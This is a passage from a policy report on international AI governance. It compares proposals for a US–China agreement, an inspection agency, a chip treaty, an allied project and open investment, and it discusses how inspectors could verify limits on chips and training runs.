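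Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are members, and American rules now also restrict chip shipments to all three. They may want Chinese models and training along with American chips, so choosing a side would hurt them.

### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the current administration in September 2026, although President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and President Xi then met in Washington on 25 September and agreed only to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Their November meeting in Shenzhen did not settle the disputes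 over chips.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a small precedent for agreement between the United States and China when both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check that the other is complying, but each has its own reasons to comply.

### Designs for stronger bodies

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with joint tests. It would then agree on safeguards, check whether countries' own regulators enforced them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help members benefit from the technology.

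Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections are compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. A similar exemption would be a serious flaw in an AI treaty. If it covered the United States and China, inspectors would have a right to see only 18% of the world's compute.

Belfield's second proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to accept inspection. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Exporters would give every chip an identity number and enter it in a register, then track each change of owner and audit a random sample. The import restriction would put considerable pressure on a country such as Malaysia or France, which has no other source of such chips. It would put much less on China, which has been blocking imports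 of Nvidia's H200, and could put none on the United States, whose own export controls would be the main means of enforcing the agreement.

In a third design, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private project at a few very secure sites. They would start with a pilot, add the other American and allied projects if it worked, and eventually seek agreements with rivals. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. Security is a strong argument for it, since in 2024 no AI company could reliably protect itself against criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign intelligence services.

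Belfield also expected costs to push companies towards a joint project, because a leading training run in 2030 might need hundreds of billions of dollars. That argument is weaker now that the largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing clusters, since several of them may be able to afford such a run. Allies would also want protection against another sudden loss of access like the one in June 2026.

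The United States and China could also write an agreement themselves and invite others to join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this in 1963 with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which more than 100 countries signed. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each of the three could detect from outside the others' territory, but not underground tests, which were harder to detect. An AI agreement on the same principle would begin with things each side can observe for itself, such as the release of model weights.

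In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies continue to develop AI under the laws of their home country, but that people and governments everywhere, including rivals, be able to buy shares in them. The home government would promise not to seize the companies, and many powerful investors would have a reason to hold it to that promise. Bostrom thinks this is more realistic than a project run by the UN, which current power-holders would have little reason to support and which might be too slow to compete.

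Bostrom argues that shareholding would also be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared all the gains equally among themselves, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is only slightly more equal, though taxes on the profits would spread the gains further.

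Owning shares in a company also gives limited control over it. Bostrom describes how a company could separate profits from control by issuing three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, holders of the third class would have 85% of the votes. Even shareholders with many votes could not overrule the company's home government. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar had already invested in Anthropic when the US government forced it to withdraw its models from foreigners.

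Bostrom lists stronger forms of influence for other governments, including regulating products at home and, as a last resort, seizing data centres on their territory. One technical option would let a set number of governments, acting together, switch off important hardware remotely. The United States would be unlikely to accept this because it would give those governments real power.

### How inspectors could verify an agreement

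A limit on training is harder to verify than a limit on nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but a chip looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore divides verification into finding the chips and then establishing what they are being used for.

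To find the chips, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to check that none leave. They would also track new chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for secret sites. Later, chips could report their own location. A server would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds of the message being sent proves that the key is within 600 kilometres of the server. Someone could have removed the key from the chip, however, so the chip must be very hard to tamper with.

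An international count of chips would have to be nearly complete, because repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take only 146,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of China's stock at the end of 2025 and 1% of America's. China's existing chips would also be hard to find, because it is unclear how many were smuggled in. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nine times as many as the training run would take.

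To establish what the chips are being used for, inspectors would first set aside chips and sites that could not contribute to a large training run. The remaining data centres would keep records of their work, and inspectors would check enough of it to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. Grok 4's training would take about 350 million hours on one H100. This is 2% of the chip-hours available in China in a year and less than 0.3% of those in the United States, so inspectors would have to account for over 99.7% of American computing time to rule out a single such run.

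Inspectors could check the records by repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. No such data centre exists, and building one would be difficult. Inspectors could also try to recognise training from a chip's power use, but a state that wanted to cheat could probably disguise the training.

Scher and Thiergart think it more promising to limit the data that can pass between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. If the group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would allow that, but a full update to a model with 100 billion parameters would take more than two days to send, so ordinary training across many groups would be far too slow.

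Recent decentralised training methods make this limit much less secure. With the compression that Covenant-72B's developers used, the same update would take about 46 minutes to send, and each group could train for a long time between updates. A secret run would be slow and wasteful but perhaps possible. The limit would also do little to prevent reinforcement learning, which needs far less communication between sites.

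| Task | Possible now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Find chips | Visits, counts, cameras, sales records | Chips that securely report their location |
| Check how chips are used | Interviews, protection for whistleblowers, limits on data links after small changes | Trusted data centres for repeating work, tamper-proof monitors attached to chips |
| Check that a tested model is the real one | A basic version, using secure areas inside existing chips | Protection against a foreign state's hackers |

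Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of attached monitor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most other methods needed years of research. They concluded that verification was feasible even at short notice if governments let inspectors in, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. That is plausible for very large runs by governments that mostly cooperate. Judging by the figures above, ruling out one hidden run by a government determined to cheat would be much harder.

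### What a US–China agreement would cover

An agreement limited to American and Chinese territory would cover 82% of the world's AI compute, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China. It would also bind the governments of all the leading developers. But if China's 2 million H100-equivalents were a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025, the 18% left out came to about 3.6 million, enough for about 25 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. No single country held all of these chips, but the EU's share alone, about 5% of the world total, would have been enough for nearly seven such runs.

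The two governments could close much of this gap by writing the agreement to cover their companies as well as their territory. It would then apply to American cloud companies' data centres abroad and to the chips that Chinese developers rent there. The United States could also require foreign buyers to accept the same limits as a condition of export licences, which would cover most other buyers of advanced chips.

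The agreement would still not cover model weights that people had already downloaded or training runs too small to count. Nearly four in five of the world's people live outside both countries. Their governments might join for access to chips, but they would have had no part in choosing the limits.

### If computing power or dangerous abilities spread

The designs depend on concentration to different degrees:

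| Design | Chips stay concentrated | Many countries can train frontier models | Dangerous models run on cheap hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Few sites to inspect, but needs American and Chinese consent | Most useful here, though costly | Can set standards and share warnings, but cannot find users |
| Chip treaty | Strong pressure on importers | Weak if there are rival suppliers | Limits only large-scale use |
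| Allied project | Could include most frontier training outside China | Loses its lead | Could develop defences |
| US–China agreement | Covers 82% of compute | Covers less each year | Useful only before weights are public |
| Open investment | Spreads profits more than control | Gives investors and governments more companies to choose from | Does little |

If chips remain where they are, a US–China agreement is the most effective design, because it needs the fewest signatures and inspectors. The same agreement would be much weaker if the two countries' combined share fell to 45% and twenty others split the rest equally. Covering 90% of the world's compute would then take 19 governments, whereas the United States, China and the EU now have about 87%. A standing agency would make more sense in that case, since no two governments could represent the others.

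Splitting training runs across sites would give inspectors more work even if each country's share of chips stayed the same. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. If all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had been in sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each, there would have been about 4,000 sites. The IAEA already monitors more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, so an agency with enough money and staff could monitor that many sites, though not every office with a few servers.

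All five designs would fail as means of control if dangerous models could run on few chips. About 35 H100s can hold Kimi K3, and no inspector could find every group of chips that small. Governments would have to act before developers published the weights, for instance by agreeing that neither country would allow a model's open release until it had passed certain tests. Open models trail the best closed ones by about half a year, so governments would have little time after a dangerous ability first appeared. By comparison, the Council of Europe convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature.

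After publication, international bodies could still help defenders by circulating warnings, giving hospitals and utilities in poorer countries access to strong models, and coordinating controls on other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA. Wilson's 2013 proposal, which includes laboratory safeguards and oversight of publications, suits this situation better than a treaty about chips.

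### Fewer parties or more powerful vetoes?

Scher and Thiergart see concentration as an advantage, because fewer governments have to take part for verification to work. The objection is that it also lets either of the two governments make an agreement nearly worthless by refusing to join.

A calculation supports the case for fewer parties. Suppose that every government with a large share of chips must accept an agreement, and that each decides independently. If there are two such governments and each has a 30% chance of accepting, the chance that both accept is 9%. With ten governments, each would need about a 79% chance of accepting for the chance that all accept to be 9%.

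If ten countries held equal shares of the world's compute, an agreement among nine of them would still cover 90% of it. Today, an agreement that every country except China joined would also cover 90%, but one without the United States would cover only 28%. The United States therefore has a much stronger veto than China. China's veto matters mainly because American leaders are unlikely to accept limits that do not apply to their main rival, and because the best open models are Chinese.

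Concentration may also make the United States less willing to join an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that Washington might not need one if it kept its lead through export controls and protected its companies' models from theft, since it could then regulate frontier development at home. A country with seven times its rival's compute has reason to prefer that course. In 2026 the US government opposed the UN panel and rejected a global framework, which fits this concern better than the argument that concentration makes agreement easier by leaving fewer parties to negotiate. That argument would matter more if a serious accident or the loss of its lead changed Washington's mind, because it could then negotiate with one main counterpart.

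The incident-notification system that the two governments are discussing would not need inspectors or limits on training. But each government would first have to learn of incidents from its own developers, and neither country's national AI rules require companies to report accidents in internal tests.
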